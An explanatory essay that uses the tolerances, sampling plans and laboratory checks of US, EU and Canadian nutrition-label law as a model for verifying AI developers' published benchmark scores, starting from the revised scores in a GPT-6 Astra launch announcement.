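# Nutrition-label tolerances and laboratory checks as a model for verifying AI benchmark scores

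## What a food label and a model card each declare

The figures that a producer states on a nutrition label for energy, fat, sugar, salt and so on are called declared values. When an authority tests the food in a laboratory, it gets a measured value for each. The two rarely match exactly, because crops vary between harvests, vitamins break down in storage and laboratory methods have errors. Food law therefore sets a tolerance, which is the largest difference between the declared and measured values that still counts as compliant.

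Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models also publish figures about their own products. They run a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the score in a launch announcement or in a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model and its test results. (Developers call the longer ones system cards.) Benchmarks can measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Customers choose products partly based on these scores, so it matters whether outsiders can check them. Food labelling offers a long-established way to check figures that producers write themselves.

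### The Astra launch

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with an announcement full of benchmark scores, some of which changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and then republished it. The company would not disclose its reasons for the withdrawal but said they were unrelated to the scores. Astra's rate of hallucinations, or confident false statements, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next evening.

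The figures for four other metrics also changed between the same copies. The table shows some of these changes, and its last column gives the figures from a later version of the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 is a rival model from Anthropic. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

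| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening | Later page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

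Some of these changes made Astra compare less favourably with other models. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score reduced Astra's lead, and OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health benchmark, HealthBench Professional, by one to two points. The corrections continued after that week. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The corrected card lists 64.7 for HealthBench Professional, up from 63.4 on the launch page. Scores also differed between language versions of the page. OpenAI's Dutch version listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 93.2% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while the English version listed it at 93.7%.

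OpenAI told Forlini in a statement that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. A few points of noise change little in a score of 97.6% but can halve an error rate of 4.2%. The pattern also fits random noise rather badly, because the rates for Astra and Sol fell together and then returned to exactly the old values. That looks more like a switch between two versions of the test or its grading, though OpenAI gave no cause for this particular change.

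Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the hallucination figure, not even the number of test items. An outsider would need that number to judge whether the drop from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. The drop would amount to 11 answers on a 500-item test but 110 on a 5,000-item test, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

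It is unclear what the test counts. The card's section on hallucinations covers ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, but the launch figure seems to measure something else. In the text of the announcement, OpenAI refers to misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, and puts Astra's rate at a third of Sol's, which is about the ratio of 4.2 to 12.2. "Hallucination rate" therefore probably does not mean the share of wrong facts in Astra's answers.

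### How a producer fills in a nutrition label

A food company also writes its own figures. In its *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the manufacturer responsible for the values on the label and does not prescribe how to determine them. It recommends laboratory analysis by recognised official methods. A company may also voluntarily submit its nutrient data for review.

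The European Union's rules are similar. Under Regulation 1169/2011 on food information, a producer can analyse the food, calculate the values from what it knows of the ingredients, or calculate them from generally accepted data such as reference tables. Suppose a muesli is 60% oats, which contain 7 g of fat per 100 g, and 40% nuts, which contain 50 g. Its fat content is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 50 = 24.2 g per 100 g, and the producer can print 24 g without testing the muesli in a laboratory. If the figures for oats and nuts came from a reference table, the ingredients in this muesli haven't been tested either.

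Whichever route the producer takes, the declared value has to be an average. The European Union defines this as the value that best represents the amount of the nutrient in the food, allowing for seasons, patterns of consumption and other causes of variation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Document for Competent Authorities for the Control of Compliance* (2012) states that declared values should lie close to the average and not at either end of the tolerance. A company that knows its biscuits contain more sugar than the label states should not use the tolerance to justify the lower figure. The draft had no legal force, but it shows that the Commission saw the tolerance as an allowance for variation.

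The FDA's *Food Labeling Guide* (2013) states that the agency does not approve food labels before products go on sale. Meat and poultry labels are an exception because they fall to the US Department of Agriculture, which must approve them in advance, as Labels Unwrapped's *Labels 101* explains. For food under the FDA, any check comes after the product goes on sale. The agency can collect packages at random, analyse them and compare the results with the label. It judges the food as a customer would buy it, not as it left the factory. In the EU, national authorities must carry out checks regularly and according to risk.

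A later test can check a declared value only if the producer and the inspector measure the same thing, so food law defines in detail what each value means. EU regulations define "protein" as the nitrogen content, found by a particular chemical method, multiplied by 6.25, and "salt" as sodium multiplied by 2.5. The values must describe the food as sold. A producer may instead describe the food after cooking or mixing, but only if the preparation instructions are detailed enough for someone else to prepare it the same way. This last rule is relevant to AI models, because nobody can test a model without preparing it in some way.

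### What lies behind a benchmark score

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so to test it on anything longer than a quiz question, a tester has to surround it with other software, called a harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, writes that the harness sets which tools the model can reach, what it remembers between requests and how its context (the text it has in view) is managed. A harness also fixes the prompts and the number of attempts. Changing the harness can change a score substantially. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

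The harness is one part of elicitation, which covers everything a tester does to draw out a model's performance. Elicitation also includes reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers, and the budget of time and money for each task. Weak elicitation can make a capable model score poorly. Test conditions are all the settings behind a score, including the exact version of the model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, gave Forlini a similar list: the checkpoint, the time and compute the model may use, the harness, and the grading. Grading is included because the grader is often another AI model, which may not mark the same answer the same way twice. Chen did not find it odd that scores change in the last days before a launch, since all these conditions are usually still changing too. He wanted companies to state what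 had changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

Sol's 5.5% in the last row of the table is hard to interpret without knowing how the test works. OpenAI built the benchmark from 20 serious flaws found across 13 releases of Chrome, all in V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model must write an attack that makes the browser run code of the attacker's choosing. Some of the flaws may not allow this under the test's rules, so 100% may be out of reach for any model. The test also stops after 300 turns, each consisting of an action by the model and its result. In a footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of this limit, which a customer using the highest effort setting would not face. It adds that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

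Both numbers are correct for their own conditions. If every flaw counts equally, they differ by about one successful attack in 20. But the company's reasons do not quite agree. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy. According to the footnote, however, the 5.5% does not match what customers get. Both may be true, but an outsider who wanted to repeat the test would still have to guess which setup to build.

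Under its tables, OpenAI notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", and that it ran the tests in a research environment or through its API, where the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Reporting the maximum is reasonable, because anyone worried about misuse wants to know a model's best performance rather than its typical one. But a food label declares an average, which should turn out too high about as often as too low when someone checks it. A maximum over several settings will tend to be higher than the score at any ordinary setting, even if everyone is honest. A checker would first have to know which effort level produced the best score.

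Sometimes a score comes from a different model than the one named in the column heading. For two benchmarks, the scores that OpenAI lists under Anthropic's Fable models come from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. A footnote discloses this, but many readers won't look for it.

### Nutrition labels for AI

In 2018, a group of researchers borrowed the idea of a food label for AI documentation. They proposed a Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary of a training dataset's contents that would help developers spot gaps and biases before using the data. In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a model card with each model. This short document would describe the model's intended uses and how well it performs under different conditions and for different groups of people.

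Lawmakers have since applied the idea to training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, and the EU's AI Act has a comparable requirement for general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines these rules and finds what it calls an enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that they disclose it accurately. The paper illustrates the gap with US food labels, which have enforcement problems too, but considers the problem worse for AI, because someone who can only query a finished model has almost no way to tell whether the developer described the training data truthfully or whether the people in the data gave their consent.

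Their argument is about data. Scores are easier to check, because anyone with the model, the tasks and the test conditions can rerun the procedure that produced them. In that respect, a benchmark score is much more like the fat content of a biscuit than a dataset summary is. But developers mostly copied the food label's appearance, a standard document with figures in rows. They much less often adopted the parts that let an inspector dispute a figure.

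One of those parts is a fixed list of what to declare. A biscuit maker cannot print the fibre content and leave out the sugar. AI developers choose which benchmarks to highlight. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 highlighted benchmarks across 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Most of the benchmarks therefore have no second company's figure for comparison. When the benchmark is also internal, like the one behind Astra's hallucination rate, outsiders may not have access to the tasks either.

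Outside testing does exist. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra itself. The OpenAI system card includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. But Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of Astra, and both Apollo and the Institute ran tests of their own design rather than repeating OpenAI's. Such tests are valuable and can reveal behaviour that the developer missed, but they do not show whether 4.2% was right.

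To verify a benchmark score, a checker would need roughly what a food inspector has: a clearly defined declared value, a sample of the product customers get, an agreed test method, a margin for legitimate variation, and a consequence when the measured value falls outside that margin. Food regulators developed these for products that stay much the same on the shelf, whereas a model's score depends on the test harness, and its developer can replace the model quickly. Which parts of the food system carry over to AI scores, and under what conditions?

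## How food law sets the permitted deviation

The United States, the European Union and Canada all allow a deviation of about 20% for the main nutrients. They differ in whether a value may be too high or too low, how they treat small amounts and rounding, and who bears the risk of laboratory error. These details often decide whether a product passes.

### The US limits

The American rule is in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 101.9(g). The FDA divides the measured value by the declared value and expresses the result as a percentage. The required percentage depends on the nutrient and on how it got into the food.

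Vitamins, minerals, protein and fibre that a manufacturer has added must be at least 100% of the declared value. Where they occur naturally, the minimum is 80%, as it is for total carbohydrate and unsaturated fats. Calories, sugars, total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium must not exceed 120% of the declared value.

In its labelling manual, the FDA gives the example of a product that declares 6 mg of vitamin C per serving but contains 4.8 mg, or 80%. The label complies if the vitamin occurs naturally in the food and fails if the manufacturer added it. A food that declares 6 g of fat but contains 8 g, or 133%, also fails. Under the regulation, as quoted in OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*, a food that falls below one of the minimums "shall be deemed to be misbranded", the legal term for a food whose label is false or misleading.

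The FDA sets no numerical limit for errors in the other direction. It usually accepts "reasonable" excesses of vitamins or protein, and reasonable shortfalls of fat or sodium, as long as they are within good manufacturing practice. A biscuit with somewhat less sugar than its label states is therefore rarely a problem.

The FDA normally sets a lower limit for total carbohydrate, but it sets an upper limit in products such as sweets and fruit drinks, where sugars make up 90% or more of the carbohydrate. Without this exception, total carbohydrate in these products would have a lower limit even though sugars, which are almost the same substance there, have an upper one.

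### Why the limits run one way

A one-sided limit restricts error in one direction only. Canada's limits are nearly the same as the American ones, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's (CFIA) *Nutrition labelling compliance test* explains the reasoning behind them. For most nutrients, the health concern is mainly eating too much or mainly eating too little. A label that understates salt can harm people who are limiting it, and one that overstates calcium can harm people who need it.

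Some respondents to the agency's consultation disagreed, pointing out that people with diabetes need an upper limit on carbohydrate and people on low-protein diets need one on protein. A minimum does not protect these groups from getting more of the nutrient than the label states. An industry representative proposed a two-sided range of 80% to 120%. The CFIA acknowledged the merits of this idea but chose a one-sided limit, partly to accommodate producers. It concluded that many manufacturers would struggle to stay within the range, and that a single limit on the more harmful side brought the greatest health benefit.

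Added nutrients get no tolerance because a manufacturer can weigh what it puts into a drink, though it can't control how much vitamin C an orange contains. Several respondents argued that a company advertising added vitamins is selling a benefit and should deliver all of it. Companies that fortify food objected that the label shows the added and natural vitamin combined, and the natural part still varies. They also noted that laboratories measure vitamins less precisely than most other nutrients. These objections are fair, but Health Canada, the health ministry, held that an added vitamin should never fall below its declared amount, and the agency followed the ministry and the American precedent.

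### The European bands

The EU limits errors in both directions. The limits are in the European Commission's *Guide à l'intention des autorités compétentes pour le contrôle de la conformité* (December 2012), the final version of the Commission's June draft. The guide has no legal force, but national inspectors and food companies both use it. The table shows the permitted deviation for ordinary foods, by the amount declared per 100 g.

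| Nutrient | Small amounts | Middle range | Large amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate, sugars, protein, fibre | ±2 g below 10 g | ±20% from 10 to 40 g | ±8 g above 40 g |
| Fat | ±1.5 g below 10 g | ±20% from 10 to 40 g | ±8 g above 40 g |
| Saturated and unsaturated fatty acids | ±0.8 g below 4 g | ±20% from 4 g | ±20% |
| Salt | ±0.375 g below 1.25 g | ±20% from 1.25 g | ±20% |
| Vitamins | +50%, −35% | +50%, −35% | +50%, −35% |
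| Minerals | +45%, −35% | +45%, −35% | +45%, −35% |

A tolerance of 20% would leave hardly any room at low levels, since 20% of 1 g of sugar is only 0.2 g. With a fixed margin of 2 g, a food that declares 1 g of sugar may contain up to 3 g, three times the declared value. At high levels, the fixed margin is 8 g, which is stricter than 20%. A food that declares 60 g may therefore be off by only about 13%.

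The three ranges for sugars join smoothly, because 20% of 10 g is 2 g and 20% of 40 g is 8 g. For salt, the permitted deviation drops suddenly at 1.25 g. A soup that declares 1.24 g of salt may deviate by 0.375 g, but one that declares 1.25 g may deviate by only 0.25 g.

These figures differ from those in the June draft, which still circulates in English. In that draft, the European Commission had not yet chosen between 15% and 20% for the main nutrients, and it proposed letting vitamin C exceed the label by 80%. The final text allows 20% for the main nutrients and 50% for all vitamins, though inspectors may accept more for vitamin C in liquids.

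Rounding widens the bands slightly. If a label lists 8.5 g of sugars per 100 g, the unrounded value could be anything from 8.45 to 8.54 g, so the inspector subtracts 2 g from the lower figure and adds 2 g to the upper one. That gives 6.45 and 10.54 g, which round to 6.5 and 11 g. A measured value between those two is within the tolerance.

The measured value must stay within the band for the product's whole shelf life. This matters most for vitamins, which break down in storage, and helps explain why their band is wide and extends further above the declared value than below it. For a food labelled as containing 24 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, the band runs from 15 to 37 mg. The food could leave the factory with 37 mg, lose 59% and still comply at the end of its shelf life. Food supplements have a tighter lower margin of 20% for both vitamins and minerals.

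A tolerance band this wide would tempt producers to print the most flattering figure that still passes. The European Commission therefore kept the draft's rule against declaring values at either end of the band. It expects companies to act in good faith by not understating fat, sugars or salt and not overstating nutrients that consumers want more of.

An inspector who finds 10 g of sugars in the food labelled 8.5 g should therefore ask how the company arrived at its figure, even though 10 g is within the band. In the French text's worked example, the inspector asks this when the measured value is below 8.5 g. This looks like a slip, because the June draft named the upper half of the band, and only the upper half fits the rule. Proving bad faith from a single test is hard, however, because about half of all results will be above the label even when the company has averaged honestly. The inspector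 would need the company's records or results from several lots.

When a value falls outside the band, the authority first considers which nutrient is involved, the size and direction of the error, how much the nutrient varies naturally, and the company's controls and past record. It may then respond with anything from further guidance to a fine.

### Stricter rules for claims

Phrases such as "low sugar" or "source of vitamin C" are nutrition claims, and EU law sets a threshold for each. The ordinary tolerances could let a product carry a claim without meeting its threshold, so the Commission tightens them on the side where the product would fail the threshold.

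A food must contain at least 12 mg of vitamin C per 100 g to be labelled a "source of vitamin C". If it declares exactly 12 mg, the inspector may excuse a shortfall only within the measurement uncertainty, the spread expected from the test itself. If that uncertainty is 20% of the result, a laboratory that finds 9.6 mg adds 1.92 mg and gets 11.52 mg. This is just above the 11.5 mg needed to round to 12, so the food passes. If the laboratory finds 9.5 mg, the sum is 11.4 mg and the food fails. The tolerance above the declared value remains wide, at 50%.

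A producer can avoid this strict test by declaring a value far enough from the threshold that the entire ordinary band meets it. The ordinary band then applies. The same goes for added vitamins, for which EU law also sets a minimum amount. For example, the food with 24 mg of vitamin C gets the ordinary band because the band's lower end, 15 mg, is above the required 12 mg. The EU is more lenient here than the United States, where an added vitamin must reach its full declared value, however high.

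If the tolerance band extends past the threshold for a claim, the threshold becomes the limit. A solid food labelled "low sugar" may contain at most 5 g of sugar per 100 g. If the label declares 4.1 g, the band would normally extend to 6.1 g, but the inspector accepts no more than 5 g. If the claim itself contains a number, as in "contains 12 g of fibre", the strict test applies to that number, even though a food needs only 6 g to be labelled high in fibre.

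### Canada's three criteria

Canadian inspectors combine packages from a lot, a batch made under uniform conditions, into three composite samples, each a mixture of several packages, and analyse each one. They then apply up to three criteria:

1. Each composite must be within 50% of the declared value, on the side that the limit protects.
2. The mean of the three must meet the actual limit. For naturally occurring nutrients this is a floor of 80% or a ceiling of 120%, and for added vitamins and minerals it is a floor of 100%.
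3. Added vitamins and minerals must also be evenly spread. The inspector multiplies the standard deviation of the three results by 0.4344 and divides it by their mean, and the answer may not exceed 0.1.

The first two limits allow for rounding. The inspector starts from the lowest value that would round to the declared one (or the highest, for an upper limit) and then applies the tolerance, which is calculated from the declared value.

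The CFIA gives the example of a granola labelled as containing 4 g of fibre per 55 g serving. Its three composites contain 2.4, 3.3 and 3.5 g, with a mean of 3.1 g. Producers round fibre to the nearest gram, so a declared 4 g may mean as little as 3.5 g. For the first criterion, the inspector subtracts half of 4 g from 3.5 g and gets 1.5 g, which all three composites exceed. For the second, the inspector subtracts a tolerance of 20% of 4 g, or 0.8 g, from 3.5 g and gets a limit of 2.7 g, which the mean exceeds. The third criterion does not apply because the fibre occurs naturally.

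The label also gives the fibre as 13% of the recommended daily value of 28 g. That figure passes too, since 3.5 g is 12.5% of 28 g, which rounds to 13%.

The granola passed only because of the rounding adjustment, which allowed the fibre to fall almost a third short of the label. Without the adjustment, the floor would have been 80% of 4 g, or 3.2 g. The FDA compares the laboratory result with the rounded figure printed on the label, which puts this granola at about 77%, below the American floor of 80%.

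The second example is a vegetable oil that declares 9 g of fat, 0.5 g of saturated fat and 0 g of trans fat per 10 mL, and calls itself "trans fat free". Because the claim also sets conditions for fat and saturated fat, the inspector checks all three:

| | Declared | Highest value before rounding | Tolerance | Limit | Measured mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 9 g | 9.4 g | 1.8 g | 11.2 g | 9.0 g | passes |
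| Saturated fat | 0.5 g | 0.74 g | 0.1 g | 0.84 g | 0.63 g | passes |
| Trans fat | 0 g | 0.199 g | 0.04 g | 0.24 g | 0.29 g | fails |

Trans fat needs special treatment because 20% of zero is zero. A producer may declare 0 g and make the claim only if the oil contains less than 0.2 g, so the agency adds a tolerance of 20% to that figure, which gives a limit of 0.24 g for the mean. The three composites contain 0.28, 0.28 and 0.30 g. Each is just within the first criterion's limit of 0.3 g, but their mean exceeds 0.24 g, so both the declared zero and the claim are wrong. The saturated fat is 26% above its declared value but passes, again because of rounding.

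A lot can fail the third criterion even when its mean is well above the label value. For example, a fruit drink with added vitamin C declares 60 mg, and its three composites contain 50.0, 85.2 and 100.2 mg. The mean is 78.5 mg and the standard deviation is 25.77 mg. Multiplying the standard deviation by 0.4344 allows for having only three results, and gives the smallest spread that is plausible at 99% confidence. A lot fails only if this lower figure exceeds 10% of the mean. Here it is 0.4344 × 25.77 ÷ 78.5 = 0.14, or 14%, so the lot fails. With three composites, the limit is equivalent to a measured standard deviation of roughly 23% of the mean.

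For most claims, Canada allows the same 20% tolerance as for the rest of the label. It allows none for comparisons, because a tolerance could make the "reduced" product indistinguishable from the regular one. For example, one brand of sausages claims 25% less fat than a regular brand, which contains 10.4 g per serving, so the limit is 7.8 g. The sausages contain 8.0 g, which is within the tolerance for their declared value of 7 g, but the claim fails because 8.0 g is over the limit.

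### Who bears the laboratory's error

Two laboratories that test the same jar of honey will get slightly different results. In Canada, and for ordinary declared values in the EU, the tolerance already includes this measurement uncertainty, so the inspector compares the result with the limit and makes no further allowance.

In the United States, the FDA takes no action if a result misses the limit by less than the variability that chemists generally recognise for that method, food and nutrient level. If this variability is 5 percentage points, the FDA takes no action over a naturally occurring vitamin measured at 76% of its declared value, although the minimum is 80%. For meat and poultry, the Department of Agriculture also allows for natural variation in the nutrient.

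The American approach gives producers the benefit of the doubt whenever the laboratory could be wrong, so a less precise method gives them a larger allowance. The EU's strict test for claims does the same. The vitamin C product with 9.6 mg passed only because its laboratory had an uncertainty of 20%. A laboratory with an uncertainty of 5% would have added only 0.48 mg, and the product would have failed.

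Including measurement uncertainty in the tolerance favours consumers, because the limit stays the same however poor the method is. It disadvantages producers of foods whose nutrients are hard to measure, because laboratory error uses up part of the margin they need for natural variation.

Canadian companies asked for an American-style allowance in every case. The CFIA refused, saying that it had already included laboratory error when it calculated the risks of the test, and that rounding already gave producers extra leeway to consumers' disadvantage. It also noted that averaging three analyses cuts the variance due to the method to a third. It was prepared to consider an allowance for added nutrients, which is consistent because they have no tolerance to absorb laboratory error.

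### Ten per cent or twenty

Canada made nutrition labels compulsory for most packaged foods in regulations published in January 2003. Before then, consumer and health organisations wanted label values to be within 10% of the laboratory result, while industry wanted a 20% tolerance. Companies argued that 10% was hard to meet because analyses are imprecise, manufacturing varies, and the nutrients in an ingredient depend on its variety and the season.

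In the 1980s, the Canadian government allowed a 10% tolerance for fortified foods. In 1990, Health Canada introduced a 20% tolerance for voluntary nutrition labels so that manufacturers would feel able to print a lot's true average. A 1996 revision set the tolerance for claims at 10%.

In November 2002 the agency proposed a tolerance of 20% for the nutrition table and 10% for nutrients that are the subject of a claim. Sixteen stakeholders replied, including the Consumers' Association of Canada, eight national associations of producers, manufacturers or retailers, and several individual companies. Most supported 20% for the table, although one industry representative suggested 15%. Most also opposed the stricter tolerance for claims. They argued that the table and the claim are equally binding in law, that several tolerances would be cumbersome, and that small businesses would struggle. In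 response, the agency adopted 20% for both, which also matched the United States, Canada's main trading partner. Because so many replies came from industry, the majority for 20% is weak evidence of what consumers wanted.

The statistical argument for the 20% tolerance was better. The agency assumed that the nutrient varied by 40% between packages and the laboratory method by 7%. It calculated that a correctly labelled lot would then fail about 6% of the time with a 20% tolerance and about 21% of the time with a 10% tolerance.

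But 40% is a lot of variation. If the nutrient varies by only 10% between packages, as it might in a well-mixed factory product, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 4% even with the 10% tolerance. The consumer groups' figure was therefore workable for uniform foods. Only variable foods needed the 20% tolerance, but makers of uniform foods also got it because Canada has a single tolerance for all naturally occurring nutrients.

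### How a producer picks a safe figure

A producer that prints the exact average can still fail a test, because one sample may happen to fall too low or too high. In its manual the FDA recommends a way to choose a figure that will pass 95% of the time. It uses a one-sided prediction interval, a limit that the next sample will probably not cross. For naturally occurring nutrients with a floor, the formula is:

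label value = (mean − t × s × √(c/k + 1/n)) × 5/4

Here n is the number of samples the producer has analysed, s is their standard deviation, c is the number of packages in each of the producer's composites, and k is the number of packages the FDA will test. Both c and k are normally 12, so c/k is 1. The factor t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n. The expression in brackets is the level that the next sample should exceed with 95% probability. Multiplying by 5/4 converts it to a label value, because the food needs to reach only 80% of what the label states.

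For nutrients with a ceiling, the producer adds the middle term instead of subtracting it, then multiplies by 5/6 because the food may contain up to 120% of the declared amount. The formula for added nutrients omits the final factor because they have no tolerance.

The manual's example is the protein in raw broccoli. Twelve composites have a mean of 4.60 g per serving and a standard deviation of 0.617 g, and t is 1.796:

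(4.60 − 1.796 × 0.617 × √(1 + 1/12)) × 5/4 = 4.31 g

This rounds to 4 g, whereas the mean would have rounded to 5 g. If the label said 5 g, the sample would have to contain at least 4 g, and with this much variation nearly one test in five would find less.

The formula can also give a figure more favorable to the producer than the mean. If the broccoli had a standard deviation of only 0.2 g, the result would be about 5.3 g of protein. The FDA therefore recommends that producers use the lower of the mean and the calculated value for nutrients with a floor, and the higher of the two for nutrients with a ceiling. This has much the same effect as the EU's rule against declaring at the edge of the band, but an inspector can check it with arithmetic, without judging anyone's good faith. The recommendation is not binding, so a manufacturer may still print the mean.

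Testing more samples has a limited effect on how close the label can be to the true average. With 12 composites, the producer has to set the label value about 1.87 standard deviations from the mean. With an unlimited number, the distance would still be 1.645, because the next sample varies even if the producer knows the average exactly. Making the product more uniform helps more.

This safety makes labels less accurate for consumers. In another of the manual's examples, which uses invented data, a food contains an average of 95.8 mg of sodium per serving, but the amount varies a lot. The formula gives 118.5 mg, and the label reads 120 mg, about 25% above the average. With the 10% tolerance that the Canadian consumer groups wanted, the formula would give 129 mg and the label would read 130 mg, so the stricter rule would make the label less accurate for a food this variable.

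## How regulators sample and measure a food

A laboratory can analyse only a few of the thousands of packages that carry the same label. Regulators must decide which packages to take, whether to mix them and which method to use. Each choice affects how often they wrongly pass or fail a label.

### From the shelf to the verdict

A worked example from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses a pasta with added iron, whose label declares 2.5 mg per 85 g serving. To check the label, the inspector first identifies a "lot", which in Canada means identically labelled products, made under conditions as nearly uniform as possible, that are available for inspection at one time. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines a lot by the code on the container, or as a day's production if there is no code. Uniformity matters because the result depends on an average. If an inspector mixed packages from a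 batch with too little iron and a batch with too much, the average could be acceptable even though neither batch matched its label.

The inspector takes at least twelve packages at random from the lot. In the United States, each of the twelve must come from a different shipping case, also chosen at random. The FDA also recommends random sampling to companies that compile nutrient data, and warns that estimates from any other kind of sample may be meaningless because the statistical theory assumes random selection. If an inspector took twelve packages from the front of one shelf, nobody could calculate how far their average was likely to be from the lot's.

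The Canadian laboratory mixes the packages in groups of four to make three composite samples. It dissolves part of each composite in microwave-heated acid and measures the iron with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. In the example, the three results are 2.42, 2.51 and 2.47 mg, with a mean of 2.467 mg. This is slightly below the declared 2.5 mg, and added iron has no tolerance. The pasta still passes because producers round amounts just below 2.5 mg to the nearest 0.25 mg, so a declared 2.5 mg can stand for as little as 2.375 mg. The composites also agree closely enough to show that the manufacturer mixed the iron in evenly.

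An American laboratory would make a single composite from all twelve packages. If it also found 2.467 mg, the pasta would have 98.7% of its declared value, below the 100% required for added nutrients. Regulators would probably not act, because the shortfall is smaller than the usual measurement error.

A result outside the limit does not always lead to a finding against the producer. The UK government's *EU Regulation 1169/2011 on the provision of food information to consumers* (2013), a letter to interested parties, lists eleven points from the EU guidance that an officer should weigh first. They include the size of the error, the company's record, whether the nutrient breaks down unusually fast in that food, whether laboratories have trouble measuring it there, and whether the product is too uneven for the sampling to compensate. The officer should also consider whether most samples from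 the lot were within the tolerance, if such data exist. A company that tests its own lots and keeps the results can therefore use them in its defence.

### One composite or three

Mixing twelve packages into one composite saves money because the laboratory runs only one analysis. The result is the average of all twelve, apart from laboratory error, but it doesn't show how much the packages differ. The Canadian fruit drink that failed for uneven mixing contained more than enough vitamin C on average, so it would have passed if the laboratory had analysed a composite of the same packages.

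Canada had used both approaches before. In the 1980s, inspectors analysed five containers of a fortified food one by one. For the voluntary nutrition labels of 1990, the health ministry switched to a single composite of twelve, as in the United States. It reasoned that manufacturers can't always control how a natural nutrient varies from one container to the next, so it didn't need to measure that variation. When labels became compulsory, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency wanted one procedure for all foods and compared the candidates by how often each would lead to a wrong verdict.

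A check can go wrong in two ways. Producer's risk is the chance that a correct declaration is wrongly rejected, and consumer's risk is the chance that a wrong one is wrongly accepted. Both depend on how far the measured mean is likely to stray from the lot's true mean. For twelve packages in three composites, the agency's published risks correspond to this formula:

variance of the measured mean = P²/12 + M²/3 + B²

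P is the variation between packages, M is the variation between repeated analyses in one laboratory, and B is the combined variation between laboratories and between lots. All three are standard deviations, expressed as percentages of the true mean. The agency assumes M is 7% and B is 3%, and lets P range from 10% for a uniform food to 40% for a very variable one.

With P at 40%, the variance is 133.3 + 16.3 + 9 = 158.7, so the standard deviation is 12.6%. Suppose the label is exactly right and the nutrient occurs naturally, so that the floor is 80% of the declared value. The lot then fails only if the measured mean is more than 20 percentage points, or 1.59 standard deviations, too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens in 5.6% of checks.

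Now suppose the lot contains only 70% of what the label declares. It passes if the measured mean is at least 10 points too high. The standard deviation is 12.6% of 70, or 8.8 points, so the error must be at least 1.13 standard deviations, which happens in 12.8% of checks. For a uniform food, with P at 10%, the same lot passes 0.7% of the time, and a correct label almost never fails. The agency rounds these results to a consumer's risk of 1% to 13% and a producer's risk of up to 6%.

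One passage in the agency's document gives the consumer's risk as 3% to 17% instead. Those figures are close to the table's entries for package variation of 20% and 50%, so they probably come from the wrong columns.

Changing the numbers of packages and analyses adapts the formula to the other plans. The results in the table use an 80% floor for every plan and leave out the FDA's extra allowance for laboratory error.

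| Sampling plan | Lot at 70% passes, uniform food | Lot at 70% passes, variable food | Correct label fails, uniform food | Correct label fails, variable food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three composites of four (Canada) | 1% | 13% | under 1% | 6% |
| One composite of twelve (FDA) | 4% | 15% | under 1% | 7% |
| One composite of six (US Department of Agriculture) | 5% | 21% | 1% | 13% |
| Five packages analysed singly (Canada, earlier) | 1% | 22% | under 1% | 14% |

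Repeating the analysis helps a lot when a food is uniform, because most of the error comes from the laboratory. For a variable food, most of the error comes from differences between packages, so the number of packages sampled matters more. Analysing five packages individually takes more laboratory work than any other plan here, but it does worst on variable foods because it covers only five packages.

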